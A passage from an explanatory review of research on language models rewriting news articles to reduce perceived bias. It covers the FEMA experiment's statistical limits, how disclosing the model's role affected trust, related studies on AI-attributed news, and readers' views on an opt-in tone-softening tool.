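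The data are too weak to support much more than that. With 45 readers per version, the experiment would reliably detect only differences between versions of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those of reframing headlines. Some readers may not have been paying attention. On average, readers rated every version as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, and the researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written comments as irrelevant, copied, machine-written or otherwise unusable. A single article about disaster relief may also provoke less partisan feeling than one about abortion or immigration.

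Khatiwada and colleagues link the high bias rating of the emotional, balanced version to the hostile media effect, but they did not test for that effect because they did not compare how Democrats and Republicans rated the same version. An article that uses inflammatory language on behalf of both sides may simply seem biased to everyone.

### Telling readers that a model rewrote the text

Participants in *Can AI Debias the News?* did not know that a model had rewritten some of the headlines. A publisher who used such a tool would probably have to tell its readers, and this disclosure could cancel out a small gain in trust.

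After readers in the FEMA experiment had rated the article, Khatiwada and colleagues told them that a language model had modified it, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. According to the paper's abstract, this disclosure modestly improved trust, but in the results average trust fell by about 0.26 points, a barely statistically significant drop (p = .042).

Disclosing the model's involvement may not have caused even this small drop in trust. Readers learned about the model and saw the original article at the same time, so they may have reacted to the model's changes rather than to its involvement. The average ratings are consistent with this. Trust fell from 5.42 to 4.87 for the emotional, one-sided article and from 5.20 to 4.87 for the neutral, one-sided one, but rose from 5.27 to 5.49 for the neutral, balanced one. None of these changes was statistically reliable. A better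 test would tell only half the readers about the model and would not show anyone the original.

Earlier studies disagree about the effect of disclosing that a machine wrote a text. Khatiwada and colleagues cite Parshakov and colleagues, who found that people preferred machine-written content until they learned where it came from, and Rossner and colleagues, who found that disclosure made no difference to the credibility of sports journalism. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) conclude from an experiment on how people choose news that automated news faces public mistrust and substantial resistance from readers, and they doubt that AI will expose people to more diverse views. Their study concerned news attributed to AI, and readers may be more tolerant of a human article that a model has only toned down.

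Khatiwada and colleagues asked 225 participants about an opt-in tool that would make the language of upsetting news less distressing or inflammatory without altering the facts. Twenty-nine per cent would be comfortable relying on it without conditions, 34 per cent would be comfortable only with clear labels, 25 per cent only with human oversight, and 9 per cent not at all. In their comments, many also wanted easy access to the original article, which would let them check whether only the tone had changed.
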